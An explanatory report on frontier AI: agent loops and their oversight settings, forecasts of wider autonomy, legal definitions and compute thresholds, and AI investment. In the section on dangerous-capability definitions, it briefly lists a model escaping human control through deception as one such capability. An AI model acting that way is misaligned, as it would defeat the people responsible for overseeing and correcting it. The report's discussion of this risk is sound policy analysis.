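# Frontier AI and the forecast that much broader autonomy may arrive soon

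## Frontier models, AI agents and what wider autonomy would be

Frontier AI usually refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models of a given time. Developers increasingly offer these models as agents, systems that take a goal from a person and work through many steps without that person choosing each one. Many forecasters expect agents soon to carry out long and varied work with little human supervision. Other researchers expect this to take decades, and some doubt that it will happen at all. "Autonomy" here covers how long the work is, how varied it is and how closely people supervise it. A system can become more autonomous in one of these respects but not the others.

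### How developers train a model

Nearly every current agent is built on a foundation model, which a developer trains on broad data and people can then adapt to many tasks. Researchers at Stanford University coined the term in 2021. The best-known examples are large language models, such as those in OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. A large language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts, and fixed rules for combining them with a piece of text to produce more text.

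The first stage is pretraining. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The training program compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make that token more probable. The predictions are random at first, but according to the UK government's October 2023 discussion paper *Frontier AI*, a fully pretrained model is significantly better than people at predicting the next word of a randomly chosen document. This skill has little use in itself, but models that predict code or mathematics well also tend to solve problems in those subjects well.

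A pretrained model continues text but doesn't reliably do what someone asks, so developers fine-tune it on curated examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a rule scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score may reflect human raters' preferences or come from a computer that checks whether the code runs or the number is right. To train models for agent work, developers treat a whole series of actions as one attempt and score it at the end. The method is easiest to apply where a computer can check the result. A business plan is much harder to score than a program with tests, and this difference affects how many kinds of work agents will master.

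All of this is arithmetic, and researchers count it in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP that went into training it. For pretraining there is a common rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training program calculates the correction. A model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) that trains on 10 trillion tokens (10^13) therefore needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Reinforcement learning adds to this total. In 2023 the UK government wrote that pretraining took the vast majority of compute, but reinforcement learning's share has grown since. The FLOP per second that chip makers advertise measures speed, not the total number of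 operations.

### How a model becomes an agent

On its own, a language model can only respond to text with text. To turn it into an agent, a developer connects it to tools, which are programs that search the web, change files or run commands. The developer also writes a surrounding program, called the harness or scaffold, that keeps calling the model until the job is finished. The software developer Simon Willison defines an agent as a language model that uses tools in a loop to achieve a goal. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide published in December 2024, distinguishes agents from workflows. In a workflow, a programmer sets the order of the steps in advance, whereas in an agent the model chooses each step based on the result of the last one, so nobody has to know beforehand how many steps there will be.

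*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and calls the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final message, and control then passes back to the user. Because the model can act on the computer only through the harness, a developer can install a permission check or a spending limit there.

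The growing prompt serves as short-term memory because it contains every earlier step. The model's context window, the maximum number of tokens for a single call, limits the prompt's length, and Bolin notes that an agent making hundreds of tool calls might exhaust that limit. Codex therefore compacts the record, replacing it with a shorter one once it passes a certain size. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the manual for the company's coding agent, compaction may lose detailed instructions from early in a conversation, so users should put lasting rules in a file that the harness loads afresh. Claude Code also saves notes between sessions and loads the first part of them when it next starts. These notes do not change the model's parameters, which stay as they were after training.

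### One software task, from instruction to result

Anthropic's developer documentation gives a small example. A user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", where auth.ts is a file of code and the tests are short programs that check whether the code works as it should. On the first pass through the loop, the model requests a run of the tests, and three fail. On the second, it requests the contents of auth.ts and the matching test file. On the third, it edits auth.ts and has the tests run again, and all three pass. On the fourth, it reports the fix in one line and requests no tool, which ends the loop.

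A person wrote the instruction and will receive the report, and a setting determines whether anyone steps in between. In Claude Code's manual mode, the program asks for approval before file edits and shell commands, so this task would produce three approval requests, two for the test runs and one for the edit. A mode that accepts edits automatically would leave only the two requests for test runs. In auto mode, a classifier (a separate automated check) reviews most actions in the background and blocks risky ones, so this task would probably run without any approval requests. The person can also interrupt at any moment or set limits in advance. A cap of two passes would have stopped this job before the edit. If the person refuses a request, the refusal goes back to the model as the tool's result, and the model typically tries another route or reports that it could not continue.

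Someone then has to review the agent's work. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* describes the ordinary pattern, in which the agent returns something that seems to work, and the user checks it by hand and writes the next prompt. Tests can check only the behavior they cover, and in *Building effective agents* Anthropic called human review crucial for determining whether a fix suits the rest of the software.

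### Longer tasks, more kinds of task, less supervision

Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in 1995, is an extreme example of a longer task within a single field. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days to write out a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The result was 13 million lines long and included 29,500 intermediate theorems. Mathematicians had been working on the same project since 2024. But the task involved only one kind of work, and it was unusually easy to grade because the checker either accepts or rejects each step. Success at it is only weak evidence that the same system could run a hiring process.

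Elapsed time is a poor measure of a task's length, though. Two months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that the company's newer model had formalized the proof in 30 hours. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described a team of 1,000 agents reproducing the result, whereas the September effort had used dozens. Because elapsed time can change while the theorem stays equally difficult, researchers prefer to measure length by how long a skilled human would take. One such measure is the "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

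Long tasks are hard partly because errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never repairs a mistake will complete a 100-step task only about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes can do far better, which is why the second test run in the example above matters.

The UK government listed many kinds of tasks that the models of 2023 could do, with varying reliability: converse, write code, translate, summarize long documents, pass school exams, and explain why a new joke was funny. Almost all of these took only one answer or a short exchange. When developers put the same models into agents such as AutoGPT, an early and much-publicized example, the agents often got stuck in loops and could not correct themselves.

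People can supervise an AI agent less closely while it does the same work. When Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* in February 2026, Claude Code required users to approve each action by default. Recent versions start in auto mode, where an automated check does part of the monitoring that users used to do. A developer who asks for the same repair to the same file now answers fewer questions, even if the model is no more capable.

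Approvals are only part of supervision. Anthropic found that newer users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its stretches of work against 5% for new users. They had moved from approving each step to intervening when something went wrong. People make the same shift on harder tasks, since they don't want to approve hundreds of steps one at a time. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones.

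How much autonomy people give AI agents depends partly on trust and habit. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code went from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. Because the rise was smooth, without jumps when new models came out, Anthropic inferred that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. This is plausible but not certain, since the users and the product were also changing over those months and the data come from one company's tool.

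### The forecast at issue

The forecast is that agents will soon advance in all three respects together, far enough to carry out long and varied work while people do little more than set goals and check results. Some forecasters predict dates for milestones such as the "Superhuman AI Researcher". This is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

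Governments took up the question of wider AI autonomy in 2023, when Britain was preparing to host the first AI Safety Summit. The UK government's discussion paper for the summit defined frontier AI by comparison with the most advanced models of the day, and considered the prospect of highly autonomous agents that could do "most economically valuable tasks" better than human experts. It reported that several leading companies were trying to build such systems and believed they might succeed within the decade. In some surveys of machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave human-level machine intelligence a better than 10% chance by 2035. Many other researchers, perhaps most, did not expect AI to match human performance generally within twenty years. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because someone who gives an event a 10% chance does not expect it either. But the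 paper also described a real disagreement between experts who thought highly capable general-purpose agents might come soon and others who doubted they would ever be possible.

A companion paper, the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), drew on conversations with more than 50 experts. They defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) in varying ways, and their estimates for its arrival ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. Some thought that more compute and data, with existing designs, would keep producing new abilities. Others thought that this approach had limits and that progress would need significant new ideas as well as better hardware. The government also pointed out that many of those who expected AGI imminently had a commercial interest in it, while independent experts generally could not see the models' inner workings. According to the paper, agents would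 need better accuracy, reasoning, planning, memory and self-correction to do more than basic tasks without oversight.

The leading agents of late 2026 can do much more than basic tasks. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) says developers now build agents that sleep until an event such as a scheduled task wakes them, work without direct supervision, save what happened and go back to sleep, repeating this cycle indefinitely. Anthropic also reported that, in testing before its November release, Claude Fable 5.2 helped engineers finish software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. Anthropic chose these examples and has a commercial interest in them. Results on everyday professional work were more sober. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the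 work of Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, and none of them met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

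## How frontier AI is defined

A model can count as frontier AI under European law but not under California's. Some people defined the term to name the best models of the day, and others to single out models that might be dangerous. Legislators needed a threshold that a company could check before it started training, which neither definition provided.

### A neutral phrase until 2023

"Frontier" described pioneering research long before people applied it to AI. *Frontier AI: Tracing the origin of a concept* (Nerlich, 2023) cites an Oxford English Dictionary example of this use from 1955, about guided missiles. Nerlich found the first uses of "frontier AI" in a news database around 2018, quite a few of them in Chinese outlets. In March 2018, China Daily reported a plan by China's science minister to train people for "frontier AI-related science issues". A month later, CIO Magazine described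 China as leading in frontier AI research "such as deep learning". These writers meant advanced AI in general and did not use the term to imply danger.

The term became narrower in 2023. That May, in a paper on testing models for extreme risks, Toby Shevlane and colleagues used it for models that were close to or above the average capabilities of the most capable existing models, and that also differed from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. A near-copy of a familiar model would therefore not count, however capable it was.

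### Models that could be dangerous

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models that "could possess dangerous capabilities" serious enough to threaten public safety. Its examples of these capabilities include helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception.

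They chose "could" because most of the safeguards they proposed apply before anyone knows what a model can do. Rules that apply only after a finished model is shown to be dangerous can't require its developer to assess risks before training. No one could reliably predict which abilities a larger model would gain, either. In 2023 they believed that no existing foundation model had capabilities this dangerous, so a definition limited to models that do have them would have covered nothing. They advised regulators to assume that the next generation of leading models could qualify.

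The definition excluded narrow models, even dangerous ones. For example, researchers had already set a drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules, and it produced over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues thought more targeted laws would suit such systems better, because people who build a tool to maximize toxicity intend the harm or at least foresee it. A foundation model's developer, by contrast, trains it to predict the next token and may get a dangerous ability that nobody planned. The definition did include foundation models that someone could fine-tune into narrow but dangerous tools.

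The authors also wrote that their definition was too imprecise for law. A company needs to know before training whether the rules will apply, but the definition depends on capabilities that no rigorous method can predict. It was also unclear what counts as "sufficiently dangerous" or as "broad" training data. A regulator could keep a list of dangerous capabilities, but the list might grow until it burdened harmless models, or change too slowly to keep up. Some of the authors would have preferred to drop danger from the definition and cover any development that aims at new and broad capabilities, for instance by using more compute than any system already on the market.

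An appendix to the 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation" discusses a much simpler option, which is to define frontier AI as any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP of compute. Training a model with that much compute would have cost roughly $100 million or more at the time. The paper calls none of its options fully satisfying, but legislators soon took up the 10^26 figure.

### Models that match or exceed the best

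On July 26, 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. It defined frontier models as large-scale models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Read literally, the definition stops applying to a model once it is finished, because the model is then one of the existing models it would have to exceed.

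The British government used two definitions within two months. In April it had announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, and by September it had renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce and adopted the wording about dangerous capabilities. In October, its discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit defined frontier AI as general-purpose models with broad abilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced existing models. Adding "match" solved the Forum's problem, since the current leaders now counted. The new definition no longer mentioned danger, and it still excluded narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

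This relative definition became the usual one. Governments and companies used nearly the same words in their safety commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues also adopted it in *From Principles to Rules* (2024), so two of the people behind the danger-based definition had moved to the relative one within a year. The Center for American Progress called it "a moving relative benchmark" in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). According to the same article, "frontier developers" usually means OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, although Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are also developing frontier models.

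### Did the industry set the agenda?

Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, objected to the term "frontier AI" shortly before the 2023 summit. He wrote that the government had "let the AI industry set the agenda", that OpenAI had coined the term, and that the risks under discussion were "mostly imaginary". He wanted the summit to address people's actual hopes and fears. He was due to speak at a fringe event on subjects such as policing, workers' rights and surveillance. The choice of term mattered because no definition of frontier AI includes a narrow program that wrongly rejects job applicants, even though such a program does harm today.

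Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, asked in reply for the source of the claim about OpenAI. He said the first proper definition he could find was by Anderljung and colleagues, who included a few OpenAI staff "but predominantly others", and that he understood people had used the term earlier. The examples from 2018 and the paper by Shevlane and colleagues support him.

Stilgoe was probably wrong about who coined the term, but right that companies had a large part in shaping it. The July 2023 paper had 24 authors, of whom four gave OpenAI as their affiliation and another four gave Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere's research lab. Three of the six lead authors were at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Anderljung and colleagues themselves warned that regulators who rely on companies for expertise may end up with rules biased toward industry. Later events count against Stilgoe's remark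 about imaginary risks. By July 2026, the US government had made Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### What each kind of test catches and misses

A relative test such as "match or exceed" will still identify the best models as they improve, without anyone having to update a threshold. But a model that can help a novice break into a hospital's network can still do so after rivals overtake it and it drops out of the category. Ranking models is also harder than the wording suggests, because one model may lead at programming and trail at biology.

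Most governments want to define frontier AI because of its potential danger. A definition based on danger can exclude a highly capable model that turns out to pose little risk, and its threshold can change as society's defenses improve. However, the Institute for Law & AI (2024), in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, explained that capabilities are much harder to measure than compute, and that risk is harder to measure than capabilities. Evaluators also generally have to wait until the model exists, which is too late to apply any rule about how it is trained.

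Legislators like training compute because a developer can estimate it from the training plan and an inspector can check it afterward. It also tracks the developer's ability to pay for compliance, since compute is expensive. But compute is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. A compute threshold therefore misses dangerous models trained with little compute and covers mediocre models trained wastefully. It also leaves a gap when a company publishes a model just below the threshold and someone else continues the training. Anderljung and colleagues suggested minimal rules for publishing models within a factor of 10 or 100 of the threshold.

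Another criterion is the size of the developer, which laws usually measure by annual revenue. Anyone with the company's accounts can apply this test, and it exempts universities and start-ups. On its own it would cover a huge retailer with a weak chatbot, so legislators combine it with a compute threshold. The combination still misses a new company that has raised billions from investors and could train one of the strongest models in the world before it has any revenue.

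The Institute for Law & AI also considered a test based on what regulators know, like the one in US law on toxic substances. That law treats a chemical as new until it appears on a government list, and new chemicals face extra checks. Under a similar rule for AI, a model would leave the frontier category once regulators understood it well. This rule fits the original idea of a frontier as unknown territory, but someone would have to decide when a model is familiar enough, and no country has tried such a rule for AI.

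### The thresholds in law

The first American threshold came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. Its broad definition covered large models that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Until the Commerce Department wrote technical conditions, developers had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it learned mainly from biological sequence data such as DNA. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the most capable models of the time had used about 5 × 10^25 floating-point operations or less, so the general threshold was aimed at the next generation. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

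The European Union set its threshold ten times lower. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to be a model "with systemic risk", and its provider has extra duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. These rules have applied since August 2025. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model, based on criteria that include its benchmark results and number of users. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

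Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Every developer of such a model must publish basic information about it and report critical safety incidents. A "large frontier developer", meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks.

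New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature first passed a version that defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models, which would have covered a well-funded company with no revenue. The amended law instead uses California's compute threshold and, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), its $500 million revenue threshold. Illinois has passed a similar law. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

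The current federal category, "covered frontier model," has no public threshold. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), created the term without giving a FLOP figure. Agencies were to develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models qualified. Developers could then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing a model with other trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing.

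The White House finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. *Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) cites people who attended briefings as saying that a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but that the last two conditions are not clearly defined. A month later, a source told Axios that the definition amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean" (*Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, 2026). In Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), a source recalled only a handful of companies in the room when officials discussed the framework, and smaller developers feared that it would favor the dominant ones. Stilgoe made much the same complaint about the British summit three years earlier.

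A definition of frontier AI that excludes open models, which anyone can download and run, also excludes most of the leading Chinese models. In *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution noted "a huge overlap" between the best open models and the best Chinese models. A definition based on capability would treat equally strong open and closed models alike.

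Congress may replace this arrangement but hasn't yet. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte and others introduced in July 2026, would set duties in tiers based on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). A revised FRONTIER Act was still only a proposal in early December.

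### One model under every definition

Suppose a company trains a closed general-purpose model called Heron in 2026. The training run uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The company sells the model in Europe and the United States and earns $200 million a year. Heron is good but somewhat behind the leading models.

| Definition | Status in December 2026 | Is Heron a frontier model? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 ("exceed") | Industry usage | No, it trails the leaders |
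| UK summit, 2023 ("match or exceed") | Common usage, not law | No, for the same reason |
| Shevlane and colleagues, 2023 ("close to" the best, and different) | Research proposal | Probably, if its design is new enough |
| Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 (could be dangerous) | Research proposal | Possibly; it depends on testing |
| Executive Order 14110 (10^26 FLOP) | Revoked | No, it used 30% of the threshold |
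| EU AI Act (10^25 FLOP) | In force | Yes, by presumption, at three times the threshold |
| California SB 53 (10^26 FLOP; extra duties above $500 million in revenue) | In force | No |
| New York RAISE Act (same two thresholds) | In force from January 1, 2027 | No |
| Federal framework under Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary and unpublished | Probably not, but outsiders can't check |
| FRONTIER Act (tiers by developer size) | Bill | Uncertain; a small developer would have lighter duties |

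The danger test is the hardest to apply. A model "somewhat behind the leaders" in December 2026 may still match the models that alarmed the US government that spring. If Heron can find and exploit software flaws as well as those models could, it is dangerous by the same standard, even though better models now exist.

If the company in the example used 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train its next model and its revenue did not grow, California would treat it as a frontier developer but not a large one. It would have to report incidents but would not need to publish a risk framework. If instead its revenue rose to $600 million and Heron stayed the same, its status in California would not change, because the revenue test applies only to companies already above the compute threshold. If the company let anyone download Heron, the model would fall outside the federal framework but remain above the European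 threshold.

### Why compute thresholds go stale

A fixed compute threshold misses more of the models it was meant to cover as better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer FLOP. The May 2024 version of SB 1047 addressed this by covering both models above 10^26 FLOP and any model likely to perform as well as one that had used that much compute in 2024. In its 2023 discussion paper, the UK government cited research suggesting that better algorithms roughly halved compute requirements each year. At that rate, matching a 10^26 FLOP model from 2024 would take only about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Heron used 3 × 10^25, so the draft would probably have covered it. The halving rate is approximate, but it makes no difference under SB 53, which has no equivalent clause and a threshold well above the compute Heron used.

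Training compute also doesn't reflect improvements that use little of it. Better prompts, tools and scaffolds, or a small amount of fine-tuning on good data, can make a finished model considerably more capable. If two companies started from identical models, the one that built the better agent around its copy would have the more capable system, even though both had the same FLOP count.

A compute threshold can also cover models that are nowhere near the best, because more companies can afford 10^26 FLOP as chips get cheaper. The final version of SB 1047 therefore covered a newly trained model only if it passed the compute threshold and that compute cost more than $100 million. This cost test replaced the clause about equivalent performance, so the bill no longer covered efficient models that matched the performance of larger ones with less compute.

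The United States used a similar threshold in the 1990s, when it restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by theoretical operations per second. Ordinary commercial computers soon passed the limit, so the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. The measure itself eventually became obsolete, and according to the Institute for Law & AI, the controls were then "ineffective at best" for several years.

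Anderljung and colleagues proposed lowering the threshold automatically by a formula, much as some dollar amounts in US law rise with inflation. No jurisdiction has done this. The European Commission can amend its own threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. In California, a state department recommends updates each year, but the legislature has to pass them. A federal agency would usually need months or years to change a rule. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, so Congress would be wise to state explicitly that the agency may update the definition.

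### The public frontier and the internal one

Relative definitions compare a model with "today's most advanced models" without specifying whether unreleased ones count. This hardly mattered in 2023, but the leading companies now have stronger models than those they offer to the public, so counting unreleased models changes which models qualify as frontier.

In June and early July 2026, the best model an ordinary customer could use depended on government decisions as well as on what companies had built. Anthropic had announced Mythos in April but withheld it from public use over safety concerns, as Axios reported in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). In June it released Claude Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) described as the publicly accessible version of Claude Mythos 5. On June 12, Commerce Department export controls removed both models from public access. Two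 weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The administration cleared a broad launch by July 8, according to the Center for American Progress.

The laws also differ in how they treat a model that stays inside the company. California's SB 53 covers any developer that trains a model above the threshold, even if the model is never released, and requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The federal framework gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before a planned release to trusted partners, so this access period doesn't apply to a model that a company uses only for its own research. Developers can still voluntarily consult the government about models under development.

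This ambiguity also affects forecasts of autonomy. A test of a public model shows that a capability existed by the test date, but a company may have had a more capable system months earlier. The delay before release also varies. GPT-5.6 spent about two weeks in limited preview, while a company may keep a research model to itself indefinitely. A forecaster who extrapolates from public models is therefore estimating when outsiders will see a milestone. A company's own staff could be working with a system that meets a milestone such as the Superhuman AI Researcher well before then.

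## From investment to computing power

People who expect much broader autonomy soon reason that investment buys computing power, which makes models more capable, and that more capable models can work for longer with less supervision. The first step, from investment to computing power, is the easiest to check, because listed companies must publish what they spend and a large data center is hard to hide. The computing power used to train AI models has grown about 4.4-fold a year since 2010, and Epoch AI attributes most of this growth to increased spending and the rest to better hardware.

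### Where a dollar goes

Companies record most of the money as capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on assets that last several years. The biggest spenders are the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centers. Five of them (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

More than half of this investment typically goes to equipment that ages quickly. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of this spending, quotes Alphabet's breakdown for the third quarter of 2026. About 65% of the company's infrastructure investment went to servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years, and the other 35% went to data centers, which last between seven and 40 years. Memory makes up 63% of the component costs of AI chips, up from 52% in early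 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

Epoch AI has also modeled a typical American data center with a capacity of one gigawatt, roughly the power that a million US homes use. In the model, the data center costs $38 billion to build and equip and another $0.9 billion a year to run. With the upfront cost spread over the life of the assets, the total is about $8.5 billion a year, of which servers account for 60%. That total would rise to about $13 billion a year if the chips stayed useful for three years, and fall to $7 billion if they stayed useful for seven.

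Under the model's assumptions about power use and prices, electricity costs about $600 million a year, only 7% of the total. A company with idle chips would therefore be willing to pay several times the normal price for power, and an electricity shortage would mostly cause delays.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power. According to Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* (2026), they use their partnership deals to buy reserved chip capacity, network bandwidth and storage, not real estate. Amazon's capital expenditure becomes a running cost for Anthropic, which splits the chips' time between developing models and serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute costs for 2025 were about $4.1 billion for training and other research and $2.7 billion for serving users. The $4.1 billion covers many experiments as well as the final training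 runs.

Only a small part of the world's capital spending on AI pays for training frontier models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world total. If both divided their compute as Anthropic did, their research and training used about a tenth of the world total. Much of the rest went to smaller developers, open models, and the systems that choose what people see on social media.

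Compute for serving users also matters to the forecast. An agent calls the model at every step, so millions of long-running agents would need many chips even if training stopped. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the memory shipped through 2027 could support between 33 million and 171 million frontier-model agents running at once.

### What companies spent in 2026

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. Amazon and Alphabet each more than doubled their spending. The four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion for the full year. In January, they planned to spend at least $640 billion.

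| Company | Capex, third quarter of 2026 | Full-year plan in January | Full-year plan in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

The companies have not yet given figures for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects capex to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely. Wall Street analysts expect much the same for 2027, followed by a plateau. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives their average forecast as $777 billion for 2026, about $1.1 trillion for 2027, and between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion in each year to 2030. But their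 early forecasts for 2026 were far too low. The consensus for that year's AI capex rose from roughly $485 billion in January to about $730 billion by July, according to The Next Web (2026).

A company can drop a spending plan more easily than a signed contract. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion of other obligations, mainly leases that had not yet begun. Some of these commitments run past 2031, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. They cover equipment, energy and buildings, not all of it for AI.

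### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing show in unusual detail what an AI developer earns and owes. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the three months to September 30, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Growth from one quarter to the next slowed from about 144% to 47%.

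The company made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. It mainly blamed compute bought on short-term contracts, which costs significantly more than compute under its multi-year deals. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, traced $21.9 billion of that to non-cash changes in the accounting value of convertible notes and similar instruments. The company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit.

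Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure. It spent nearly $10 billion on these in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so the commitments equal more than 22 years of spending at that rate. If the contracts ran for ten years on average, Anthropic would owe about $90 billion a year, which is more than its annualized third-quarter revenue. The company can meet these commitments only if it keeps growing or raising money.

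Neither total is an exact measure of what will be built. Anthropic rents from Google and Amazon, so adding its commitments to Alphabet's would count some of the same data centers twice. Anthropic's stated total also leaves out a further $150–175 billion of estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Some large deals are also easy to cancel. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity until May 2029, but either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

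### From chips to training compute

Once a developer has the chips, a short formula gives the compute of a training run:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and some fail during the run.

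Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, at 40% utilization for 90 days. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

The rule of thumb from the first section estimates training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens. By that estimate, a run of this size could train a model with one trillion parameters on 50 trillion tokens.

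The chips in the example resemble Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022 and is still the industry's standard point of comparison. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives its peak speed as 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers. The peak is about half that on 16-bit numbers, which are more precise and have long been the usual choice for training. A peak speed quoted without the number format can therefore be off by a factor of two.

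OpenAI's spending on compute gives a rough idea of what the example run might cost. The company reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew that year from the equivalent of 400,000 H100s to 1.7 million. If the average was about one million, OpenAI spent about $16,000 per H100 equivalent that year, and the run would cost about $400 million. Short-term prices are higher. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for a site with the equivalent of 300,000 H100s and part of a second site. Since the price includes the second site, Anthropic would pay no more than $50,000 a year per H100 equivalent, or $1.2 billion for the same run.

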